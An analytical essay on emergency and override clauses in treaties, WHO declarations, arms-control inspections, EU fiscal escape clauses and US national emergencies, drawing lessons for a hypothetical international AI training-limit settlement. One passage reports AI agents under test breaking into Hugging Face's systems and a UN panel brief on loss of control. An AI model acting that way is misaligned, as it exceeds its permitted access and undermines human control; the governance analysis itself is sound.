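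However, states that want to cheat on a treaty do not always withdraw from it first. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, although it could have left with three months' notice. Leaving would have alerted its rivals and might have led them to restart their own programmes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after inspectors had become suspicious. A withdrawal clause probably prevents some secret breaches by governments whose circumstances have changed, but it does little to stop a government that benefits from cheating while its rivals comply.

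Drafters can also require long notice, which makes withdrawal less useful to a state that invents an emergency. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let a member leave without giving reasons, but it required two years' notice and ended for all members once one left. When Japan gave notice in 1934, the others had two years to plan for an arms race. A long notice period may protect the remaining members better than requiring reasons that nobody can reject.

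### Applying the trade test to an AI pause

The WTO panels decided for themselves whether an emergency existed and mostly let the state choose its response. A fully self-judging clause leaves both decisions to the state. The panels' approach looks like a good compromise for an AI settlement, because it would block invented emergencies without letting a foreign tribunal run a country's defence.

The first half transfers fairly well to an AI settlement. A member could not get an override by calling ordinary competition an emergency, just as the United States could not rely on the oversupply of steel. The settlement would need to put the burden of proof on the member invoking the clause and require an inquiry into who caused the event, because the panel in the Russian case was not very strict about either.

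The second half is too lenient for an override. Suppose the training limit is 10^24 FLOP, and a member proves that a rival has secretly completed a run of 2 × 10^24. The member then announces a defensive run of 10^26, fifty times the size of the rival's. The run would pass the WTO test because a stronger model would plausibly help with defence. Under the stricter wording of Article 15, the member would also have to show that an inspection, a seizure of the rival's chips or a smaller run would not be enough.

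Deference should therefore depend on what the member wants to do. A member that halts its own training or disconnects its power grid from the internet can safely choose its own response. For overrides, the settlement could set a ceiling in advance, such as no more computing power than the proven breach used. The ceiling would sometimes be too low, because a defender may need a better model than the attacker's. But inspectors could check compliance, and the ceiling would remove most of the gain from exaggerating a small violation.

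Powerful states may not accept even this much review. Russia praised a ruling in its favor. The United States stayed in the WTO after losing, but it could stop the rulings from taking effect. Neither case shows that a great power will obey a tribunal that rejects its account of its own security. A separate right to withdraw might make review easier to accept, because a government that lost could leave instead of complying.

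A state's choice between the two routes would then depend partly on how long each took. If withdrawal took four months and a ruling on an override took two years, even an honest state would withdraw. If a ruling took two weeks and withdrawal took a year, with the training limit still in force, a state with good evidence would ask for the ruling, while one with weak evidence would have to wait out the year or openly break the agreement.

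## Independent bodies that declare an emergency

The courts and panels in the cases above took at least four months to rule on an emergency. A body that must decide within days needs members, staff and access to evidence before anyone claims an emergency. Its designers have at least five choices to make:

- Who appoints the members. An enforcer that picks the experts can pick ones who will agree with it.
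- What data the body can demand. Without its own access, it sees only what the invoker chooses to show it. (UN inspectors in Iraq had the access but no power to decide.)
- Whether it advises, declares or vetoes. Others can ignore an adviser, as the European Commission may ignore an expert panel's qualified alert. A body that declares can start the emergency powers itself. A body with only a veto can stop a false alarm but can do nothing about a missed emergency.
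- What happens if it does not decide. Silence has to count as either yes or no.
- Who pays for it, and whether they can stop paying after an unwelcome decision. Fiscal councils, the independent watchdogs of government budgets, run the same risk.

### How the World Health Organization decides

The World Health Organization (WHO) has declared international emergencies since 2009 under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria is numerical, so someone has to judge whether an outbreak meets them.

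The country where the outbreak occurs must first answer four questions: whether the outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the country then has 24 hours to reply.

WHO's Director-General consults the affected country, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues without the country's consent. The Director-General also convenes an Emergency Committee of experts from a standing roster. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. It advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision.

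A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers. These are non-binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They are not allowed to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, but WHO has been renewing its May 2014 polio recommendations for more than a decade. The declaration has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General ends it.

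The official who decides therefore also picks the advisers, though member states elect that official and can choose someone else after five years. WHO can request information, but it cannot enter a country uninvited. If a government refuses its help, WHO's main recourse is to share what it knows with other countries. It depends on voluntary contributions for most of its budget and lost its largest donor when the United States decided in January 2025 to leave.

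### WHO's record

In 2009 critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm. It declared the new H1N1 influenza an emergency in April. In June it declared a pandemic, using a separate scale that measured the virus's spread but not its severity. Several European governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. WHO kept the names of Emergency Committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

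In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. A later study estimated about 280,000, no more than in an ordinary flu year, though the victims were much younger than usual. WHO had applied its scale correctly, because the virus had spread around the world. But the scale didn't measure severity, and most people thought a pandemic declaration meant that the disease was severe.

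In 2014 WHO faced the opposite charge, that it had declared an emergency too late. Guinea reported Ebola in March, and by late June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. The Emergency Committee first met on 6 August, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, after almost 1,000 people had died. According to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained, senior officials had worried in June that a declaration would anger the affected countries. WHO denied that politics had caused the delay and said a declaration would not in itself have brought more help, but a review panel it had commissioned called the delays unjustifiable. Only the Director-General can convene the committee, so worried experts could not have forced a meeting.

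The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly on whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited to declare one until 30 January, when the committee was nearly unanimous. By then confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that he could have declared the emergency on 22 January. But it also found that many governments did little throughout February, after the declaration, which probably led to more deaths than the week's delay. A body that can only advise can't ensure that governments respond to an emergency.

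When the committee split again over mpox in July 2022, nine to six against a declaration, Tedros declared an emergency anyway. Leaving the decision to one person allows action when experts are divided, but the system can then be no quicker or more independent than that person.

Member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions. It must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely among countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, coordinated action across whole governments and societies. The amendments also require the Director-General to disclose who sat on the Emergency Committee and what evidence supported the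 recommendations.

Countries rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events below the emergency level. That seems a mistake, because the problem in both 2014 and 2020 was hesitation over an all-or-nothing declaration. A lower alert level would have let the Director-General warn governments without claiming certainty. The United States rejected all the amendments in July 2025.

### What happens when members hesitate

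The regulations set no deadline for declaring an emergency, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal. Two arms-control treaties do set deadlines for approving inspections, but a failure to decide in time lets the inspection go ahead under one treaty and blocks it under the other.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

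Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, a state that accuses another of violating the treaty must justify an inspection with technical evidence, such as readings from the treaty's monitoring stations. The request then needs 30 votes on a 51-member council within 96 hours, according to the text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect. If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They send a progress report within 25 days of approval. After that, those who want to end the inspection need the votes, because it continues unless a majority of the whole council votes within 72 hours to stop it.

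The effect of these rules depends heavily on abstentions. Suppose a 51-member council votes on whether to inspect after two accusations, one true and one false. On the true one, 20 members support an inspection, 10 oppose it, and 21 abstain to avoid offending anyone. On the false one, 10 support it, 21 oppose it, and 20 abstain. Neither inspection would go ahead under the test-ban rule, which requires 30 votes in favor. Both would go ahead under the chemical-weapons rule, which requires 39 votes to stop an inspection. With this many abstentions, the default decides the outcome whether or not the accusation is true.

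A default in favour of action produces more false alarms but fewer missed emergencies than a default against it. An unnecessary inspection does far less lasting harm than an unnecessary override, so an AI settlement should probably default to action for inspections and short halts, much as the chemical-weapons rule does, and against action for overrides, much as the test-ban rule does.

The annotated AI treaty's council has 15 members. Suppose they consist of two rival blocs of five states each and five unaligned states. If it took 12 votes to stop an inspection, either bloc could always secure an inspection, because the other ten members could not stop it. If an override took ten votes, a bloc opposed by its rival would need the support of every unaligned state.

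A hostile bloc could use the inspection rule to harass its rival. The test-ban treaty limits this by forbidding simultaneous inspections of the same state, and its council can suspend a member's right to request inspections after an abusive request.

A default in favour of inspection doesn't help if nobody requests one. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, although several accused others of hiding weapons. They may have feared retaliation, exposing an intelligence source, or finding nothing. An AI settlement could let its technical staff, as well as member governments, start an inspection, so that no government had to make the accusation.

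### Candidates for AI

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But Goldberg had explained beforehand, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the organisers did not intend the summit to negotiate formal rules. For now, the candidates to declare an emergency are institutions created for other purposes.

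| Candidate | Mandate | Access | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Annual reports and occasional briefs on non-military AI | Existing research and outside experts | UN support; appointment by member states |
| National AI security institutes | Tests and advice for their own governments | Mostly by agreement with developers | The government that runs them |
| Embedded evaluators | Assessment of one company from the inside | Potentially the closest of the three | The company's consent |

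The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, no more than two may share a nationality, all must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. This gives them more independence than WHO's Emergency Committee, whose members the Director-General picks. Funding is a weaker point, because a draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) relied on existing UN resources and invited voluntary contributions, including from companies, provided they were made public.

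The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is also slow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about ten weeks later, on 21 September. The panel wrote that stopping the attack did not guarantee that humans could reliably control AI agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Ten weeks is quick for a brief by 40 scientists, but a body responsible for declaring an emergency might have only days.

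The UN scientific panel warned in its July report that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also cannot examine military AI, where the most serious accusations would arise. The United States objected to how the UN chose the panel's members. An American representative, quoted by the Inquirer, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian governments might influence those bodies. The panel could still supply a roster of experts from which to choose a smaller emergency committee.

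National institutes have the staff to test a model themselves. But Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and America's CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which relied on CAISI's assessment when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rival country would have little reason to accept either as a judge.

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI should evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the deadline rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Automatic permission does protect developers from indefinite delay, but an extension with a fixed end would keep most of that protection.

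Institutes from two rival governments could test the same model separately. If they agreed, their joint finding would be more credible than a claim by either government. A settlement could let either institute order a two-week halt but require both to support an override. Each side might then use halts to slow the other, so the settlement would need to limit how many each could order in a year.

Embedded evaluators would probably notice trouble first. The terms of their work matter because companies have so far given them less access than promised. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes letting evaluators see a company's unredacted risk reports and most capable models, and publish their disagreements as long as they reveal no confidential information. An industry-wide fund could pay them, and highly rated evaluators could be assigned to companies at random so that no company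 could choose a lenient one.

Embedded evaluators would be better suited to giving evidence about an emergency than to deciding whether one exists. If a company wanted an override because a foreign rival was secretly training a stronger model, the evaluators inside that company would know nothing about the rival. They should have the right to take evidence directly to the declaring body without the company's permission.

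Anthropic also suggested ways to have different bodies make the findings, request action and make the final decision. Under one option, a government agency could act only on listed violations, such as an independent finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and would have to ask a court to impose a remedy. In an imminent crisis, the agency could impose a provisional remedy itself, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is one company's view of how governments should regulate it, but the division of roles would also suit an international body.

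### Objections to an independent body

Governments or companies might capture the body by influencing its members. This is hard to prevent in AI because many of the people who can evaluate advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules that bar members from cases involving a former employer. She also warns that companies that help write the tests help define what counts as dangerous, so they can capture the body without influencing any of its members.

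Drawing members by lot also makes it harder for the invoker to control the panel. Suppose the invoker secretly influences six of the 30 experts on a roster. It could fill a five-member panel with those experts if it chose the members itself, but if the panel is drawn at random, the chance that they form a majority is about 4%. That chance rises to 19% if the invoker influences ten of the 30, so the roster still has to contain few such experts.

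A related objection is that the evidence may need to stay secret, because it may include trade secrets or intelligence, and a public hearing could teach others how to build a dangerous system. A declaring body can keep technical details confidential and still publish its members' names, their interests and the vote. WHO hid its advisers' names in 2009, which made people more suspicious of them. The body could also let an expert nominated by the accused state see the evidence. That expert might leak it, so an accuser may prefer to withhold its best intelligence and ask for an inspection.

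Members may also care more about avoiding blame than about being right. In the earlier example, an honest body should declare an emergency at a probability of 4.8%, because a missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm. If its members expect equal blame for either error, they will wait until the probability reaches 50%. Criticism of WHO after 2009 may have made its leaders more hesitant over Ebola, though nobody has shown that it did. Governments can also avoid blame by citing the fact that the body has not declared an emergency as a reason to do nothing.

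A body can reduce this problem by publishing its estimate of the probability instead of a yes or no. If the disaster doesn't happen, that does not show that a 10% warning was a mistake, although many people would still call it one. Making inspections automatic unless the members stop them would probably help more, since the members would not have to publicly endorse an alarm.

The most serious objection to independent bodies is that a few unelected experts could stop a country from defending itself, and would not answer to its voters if they were wrong. A settlement can reduce their power by letting them decide only whether the trigger has been met. An elected government or a council of member states would then decide whether to use the powers, within limits fixed in advance. The experts could each serve a single fixed term and be removed only for misconduct, and the parties could review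 their decisions afterwards.

The experts could still refuse an override. A government that believes a rival is weeks from a decisive advantage may not accept a refusal, however fair the procedure. Letting a large majority of the council overrule the experts, with published reasons, would give that government a way to appeal. It would have to persuade states outside its own bloc, which would be difficult if its evidence was weak and perhaps also if it was good but secret.

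## The European Union's fiscal escape clauses and independent fiscal councils

The European Union's fiscal escape clauses let governments spend and borrow more than EU rules normally allow, if other governments agree. This makes them a closer parallel to an override than a WHO declaration, which lifts no limit on what governments may do.

The rules belong to the Stability and Growth Pact. EU treaties set reference values of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's annual output) for a government's yearly deficit and 60% for its debt. The European Commission monitors national budgets, and national finance ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, can open an "excessive deficit procedure" that gives a government a timetable for correction. The procedure can lead to fines for euro countries, but no government has ever paid a fine for its deficit.

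### A clause for severe downturns

In 2011 the EU added a general escape clause to its Stability and Growth Pact for a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The Commission first proposed using it on 20 March 2020, and EU finance ministers agreed three days later. The clause left the Pact's procedures in force but let governments miss their budget targets. The ministers opened no deficit procedures over pandemic borrowing while the clause applied.

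The clause had no numerical trigger and no end date. Nobody yet had output figures for the lockdowns, so the Commission relied on its expectation that the contraction could match that of 2009. Its concern was justified, as EU output fell by nearly 6% in 2020.

Ending the clause was harder. In March 2021 the Commission proposed basing the decision mainly on whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. It expected this to happen around the middle of 2022 and planned to end the clause in 2023. Output recovered sooner, by about the end of 2021.

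After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission recommended in May 2022 keeping the clause through 2023, citing uncertainty, energy prices and disrupted supply chains. Its own forecast that month was for growth of 2.7% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023. The main indicator had already recovered and nobody was forecasting a severe downturn, so the Commission was relying on the risk of one. The fear was reasonable, because a complete loss of Russian gas could have caused a deep recession. But the risk of a downturn is a much looser trigger than an actual downturn, and the Commission adopted it without amending the clause.

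The clause ended on 31 December 2023, after 45 months, but normal supervision took longer to return. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports that the EU's own advisers believed the Commission had relaxed its surveillance in 2024, although ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries that July.

### The 2024 reform

In 2024, the European Parliament and the Council replaced these rules with Regulation 2024/1263, *On the effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance*. Each government now has a "net expenditure path", which caps the growth of its spending for several years. The cap excludes items such as interest payments and the extra unemployment benefits that a recession causes. A government can exceed the cap in an emergency in two ways.

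| | General clause (Article 25) | National clause (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole EU | Exceptional circumstances outside a state's control, with a major impact on its public finances |
| Who proposes | The Commission | The state asks, then the Commission recommends |
| Who decides | The ministers | The ministers |
| First term | One year | Any period the ministers specify |
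| Extensions | Up to a year each, any number | Up to a year each, any number |
| Independent opinion | European Fiscal Board, on extensions | None required |

Under either clause, the extra spending must not endanger the sustainability of public finances over the medium term. The ministers should normally decide within four weeks of the Commission's recommendation. Under a "comply or explain" rule, they are expected to follow the Commission or say publicly why they have not.

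The general clause now deals with much of what went wrong in 2022. It expires after a year, and the ministers can extend it only if the downturn persists. The European Fiscal Board, a panel of five independent experts, must give a non-binding opinion on any extension. The Commission appoints the members for three years and can reappoint them once, so a member who wants a second term needs the approval of the institution the Board criticises. But the Board must publish all its advice, which makes it harder for the Commission to suppress an unwelcome opinion.

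The national clause has weaker limits. Its drafters capped each extension at a year but set no maximum for the first term.

### Rearmament as an exceptional circumstance

In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to request activation of the national escape clause together to pay for defence. Under the European Commission's *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025), a government could exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP in each year from 2025 to 2028. Only increases in defence spending would count, and the Commission would settle the exact amount once final statistics were available. A government that used the whole allowance every year and borrowed all of it would add about 6% of GDP to its debt, before interest.

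The ministers approved the first 15 requests on 8 July 2025 (Tidey, 2025). They approved Austria's in February 2026 even though the country was already in a deficit procedure, according to Eunews. They approved Spain's in June, and The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* reported that 17 other countries had the same permission.

Italy received the exemption on 9 November 2026. It was the 19th state to ask, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026), so every state that had asked by then had succeeded. The same war affected all of them, so their success doesn't prove that the test is meaningless. But 19 of the 27 governments in the Council now have the exemption, and their ministers have little reason to question another state's request after making the same one.

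The Commission argues that Russia's war against Ukraine, and the threat it poses to the rest of Europe, are outside any member's control and have a major effect on budgets. Governments cannot rebuild their armed forces in a year, and a sudden cut in other spending would be painful. Article 26 gives the Commission some support, since it doesn't require the circumstances to be brief, and its provision for repeated extensions implies that some will last.

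The regulation's preamble suggests otherwise. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave "unpredictable exogenous events" as an example of exceptional circumstances, and they meant events that require counter-cyclical measures, which is extra spending to soften a recession. By March 2025 the war was in its fourth year. EU members raised defence spending by 79% between 2020 and 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU’s ability to respond to a foreign invasion by 2030*, so the need was not a surprise. The Commission blamed "decades of underinvestment", which was within governments' control, and described the four years as a transition to a "structurally higher level" of spending.

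The test for a major impact is also partly circular, because the Commission counts planned increases in defence spending as well as past ones. Italy's defence spending was 1.3% of GDP in 2024 and would stay there through 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia*. Much of the emergency's impact on Italy's budget was therefore spending that Italy had not yet begun. In the WTO dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, Japan had similarly objected that a state's own reaction should not prove its emergency.

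The European Fiscal Board (2025) took a middle position, accepting the flexibility as long as governments used it solely for defence. In March 2026, in *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans*, the Board drew attention to the "extensive interpretation" of the clause and urged governments to plan for permanently higher defence spending before the clause expired.

The war seems to have justified a period of adjustment, but an emergency clause cannot fund permanent spending. When the four years end, a government spending an extra 1.5% of GDP on defence must cut something else, raise taxes or ask for an extension. If Italy used its full allowance, the Commission projects that its deficit in 2028 would be 1.1 points of GDP higher than under its original path and its debt 1.3 points higher, so it would need further budget cuts or tax rises afterwards. The Commission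 nonetheless found that the clause would not endanger Italy's finances, but that finding depends on a promise about a later budget.

### From defence to energy

A conflict in the Middle East that began in February 2026 pushed up energy prices. In May, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked the Commission to extend the defence exemption to energy and warned that Italy might otherwise not take up EU defence loans. The Commission replied that it was not considering the national clause at that stage, according to *Italian premier warns EU fiscal rules could jeopardize SAFE program* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026).

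It changed its position about two weeks later. Governments could now use the clause for energy measures costing up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total between 2026 and 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fiscal priorities sharpen as eastern borders face urgent socio-economic risks* (2026). These measures would normally have to fit under the existing cap of 1.5%, but a government that had already used the full 1.5% for defence could exceed the cap after another assessment of its finances.

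The Commission presented this as a narrow change. It covered measures to make the energy system more resilient and speed up the move away from fossil fuels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. Emergency help with bills was supposed to stay targeted and temporary.

The European Fiscal Board (2026) opposed the change within days. It feared that governments would use the new flexibility far more than necessary, as in 2022 and 2023, when broad energy support continued long after prices had returned to normal. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, also objected more broadly that the EU's rules lose credibility if it reinterprets them for each new crisis (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*).

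The Board's opinion had no effect. At the end of September Greece asked for more fiscal room, this time for temporary help to households and businesses, according to Reporter.gr's *Ενεργειακή κρίση*. The Commission did not formally reject the idea but referred governments to the existing clause. Italy then became the first of the 19 to gain the clause for defence and energy in a single decision. It plans to use 0.3% of GDP for each in both 2027 and 2028, according to Teleborsa's *Ecofin, via libera alla clausola nazionale per l'Italia* (2026). Its finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, called the inclusion of energy "an Italian battle".

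Each widening followed a real shock, and the caps held down the cost. But the clause that the Commission opened in response to an invasion now also covers spending on solar panels and home insulation. In November the president of the euro-area finance ministers, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said that uncertainty had become "the new normal". If he is right, a requirement of "exceptional circumstances" will exclude very little.

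### What fiscal councils do

National fiscal councils do most of the EU's independent scrutiny of budgets. Since 2013, euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body produces or endorses. The councils also check whether governments follow their fiscal rules, and many must assess whether exceptional circumstances exist. Governments must follow these assessments or publicly explain why not.

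Spain used this procedure in October 2020. The government asked its fiscal council, AIReF, whether the pandemic met the conditions for suspending national fiscal rules. AIReF agreed about a week later, and an absolute majority of the lower house of parliament then voted to recognise the emergency. This resembles the division of labour suggested above for AI, in which experts judge the trigger and elected politicians decide whether to act. But it was an easy case because nobody could seriously dispute the pandemic.

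A government can satisfy a fiscal rule on paper by predicting that its finances will improve. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), by the economist Jeffrey Frankel, compared official budget forecasts from 33 countries with actual results. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. A government that promises a deficit of 2.9% of GDP in three years would end up at 4.4% if its error were average.

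Frankel and Jesse Schreger studied the euro area in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013). Governments already over the 3% limit were especially likely to predict a rapid improvement that did not happen. The bias was smaller where an independent institution provided the forecasts.

In *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?* (2019), Wolf Heinrich Reuter studied 51 rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments complied in only about half of the years, and were more likely to comply where an independent body monitored or enforced the rule.

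These are correlations, and governments that already intend to keep their budgets under control may be more willing to create a strong fiscal council. The EU's requirement that all members have one weakens this objection, but it came with other reforms and after a debt crisis that had frightened governments anyway. The regulation's preamble states that fiscal councils "have proven their capacity to foster fiscal discipline", which is more than the studies can establish. The councils probably make forecasts more honest, but their effect on borrowing is less certain.

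The councils do sometimes contradict their governments. A draft of the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) reports a survey of 32 councils in 27 countries, including Britain. Only 54% considered their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, down from 78% in December 2025. Councils in nine countries doubted that public debt would be on a downward path by the end of the adjustment period.

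Governments can ignore warnings from their fiscal councils. Bulgaria's council had reservations about using the defence clause, according to BTA's *Fiscal Council Expresses Reservations about Defence Spending Increase in Bulgaria*, but Bulgaria was among the first 15 countries to get it. In the Czech Republic, a bill before the Senate in June 2026 would have extended a national escape clause for defence from 2033 to 2036, despite the council's concern. The European Fiscal Board (2025) has noted that national councils have a limited formal role under the new EU rules.

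### Germany's unused emergency credit

Courts have powers that fiscal councils lack. The "debt brake" in Germany's constitution at the time limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can lift the limit for a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously harms its finances.

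The Bundestag did so during the pandemic and authorised 240 billion euros of borrowing for 2021. The government did not need 60 billion of this. In January 2022 the Bundestag passed a supplementary budget, backdated to 2021, that moved the unused amount into a fund for climate and energy projects in later years. The government argued that these investments would help the economy recover from the pandemic. Opposition members of the Bundestag challenged the supplementary budget in the Federal Constitutional Court.

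On 15 November 2023 the court declared the supplementary budget void, for three separate reasons:

- The Bundestag had not adequately shown how the pandemic made this borrowing necessary. It had some discretion in choosing its response, but the longer ago a crisis began and the more often parliament borrowed because of it, the more fully it had to justify the link.
- Emergency borrowing belongs to the year for which parliament declares the emergency. The government could not save the permission for later years in which the normal limit applied.
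- The Bundestag had passed the 2021 budget change after 2021 was over.

Nobody disputed that the pandemic was an emergency. The court asked whether this particular borrowing responded to it, a test the WTO panels applied only in its mildest form. The court also had a clear remedy, because most of the money was still unspent.

The ruling did not end emergency borrowing. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year too, to cover money the government had already borrowed. Germany later took a more open approach to defence spending. In March 2025 two-thirds majorities in both chambers amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake. Lawmakers had to admit that the need was lasting and find the votes to change the rule, although Germany also obtained the use of the EU's temporary escape clause.

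### Applying the fiscal model to AI

The German court's first two requirements would transfer well to an AI settlement. Suppose the members allow a defensive training run of 10^25 FLOP because a rival's model is attacking power grids. The member that trains the model should show how each part of the run helps to protect the grids, and it should not add a commercial product. If it uses only half of the allowed computation before the emergency ends, permission to use the other half should lapse. Inspectors could check the amount used from the data centre's records, but the run's purpose would be harder to establish because a model trained for defence can do many other things.

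Germany's treatment of defence also suggests how to handle a lasting danger. If a state outside the settlement becomes a permanent AI power, the members should renegotiate the training limit instead of granting repeated overrides. Some members would prefer overrides because an amendment needs wider agreement. The settlement could therefore require members to start negotiating an amendment before they can receive a second extension.

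The EU's reliance on common statistics would be hard to copy in AI governance. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, defines a deficit the same way for every member and publishes the figures, whereas AI developers hold most of the relevant data and measure it in different ways. Even public statistics can be unreliable when the state under scrutiny supplies them. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, and the final figure was higher still. Eurostat gained stronger powers to audit national accounts only afterwards.

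Delay also does less harm in fiscal policy, because a government that overspends in the meantime can make up for it in later budgets. Italy waited 59 days from request to approval, and the German court ruled almost 22 months after the Bundestag's vote. Many training runs would be over within 59 days, and cutting back afterwards would not remove the model. An AI settlement therefore could not do as the Commission does with defence spending and wait for final figures before deciding how much of an override was lawful.

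Fiscal councils have influence that an AI body would lack, because lenders read their reports and can charge a government more if they lose confidence in it. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility. The government's borrowing costs jumped, partly because pension funds had to sell government bonds in a hurry, and it reversed most of the cuts within weeks. Lenders would not charge a state more for ignoring an expert panel and resuming AI training, and investors might even reward its AI companies. A comply-or-explain rule would probably be enough for a decision to inspect a site or halt a run for two weeks, but it would be too weak for an override.

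## Automatic expiry and renewal of emergency powers

The EU's pandemic escape clause lasted 45 months, partly because it had no end date. American national emergencies have had end dates since 1976, but many have lasted far longer than 45 months.

### National emergencies in the United States

Under the National Emergencies Act, declaring an emergency lets the president use special powers in many other laws. The Act, as reproduced in the Department of Defense's *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, ends each emergency on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president gives notice that it will continue. It also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end the emergency.

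The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations since 1979. By its entries, at least 47 were in force on 24 June 2026, and the status of about six others is unclear. President Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

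A US president can renew a national emergency with one signature and very little explanation. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that President Trump extended an emergency over energy supplies in January 2026 without adding any reasons. He later renewed, for the 25th year in a row, the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues" (Truthout, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

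Congress has done little to stop this. It ignored the six-month review for over forty years, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The Act originally let a majority of both houses end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes subject to a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they fell short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025) recounts. A president therefore needs only 34 of the 100 senators to keep an emergency going. Congress has ended just one emergency, over COVID-19, in April 2023, according to the Brennan Center's list.

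Most of these emergencies have lasted so long because they provide the legal basis for economic sanctions that presidents of both parties have wanted to keep. But Congress could have put lasting sanctions into ordinary law.

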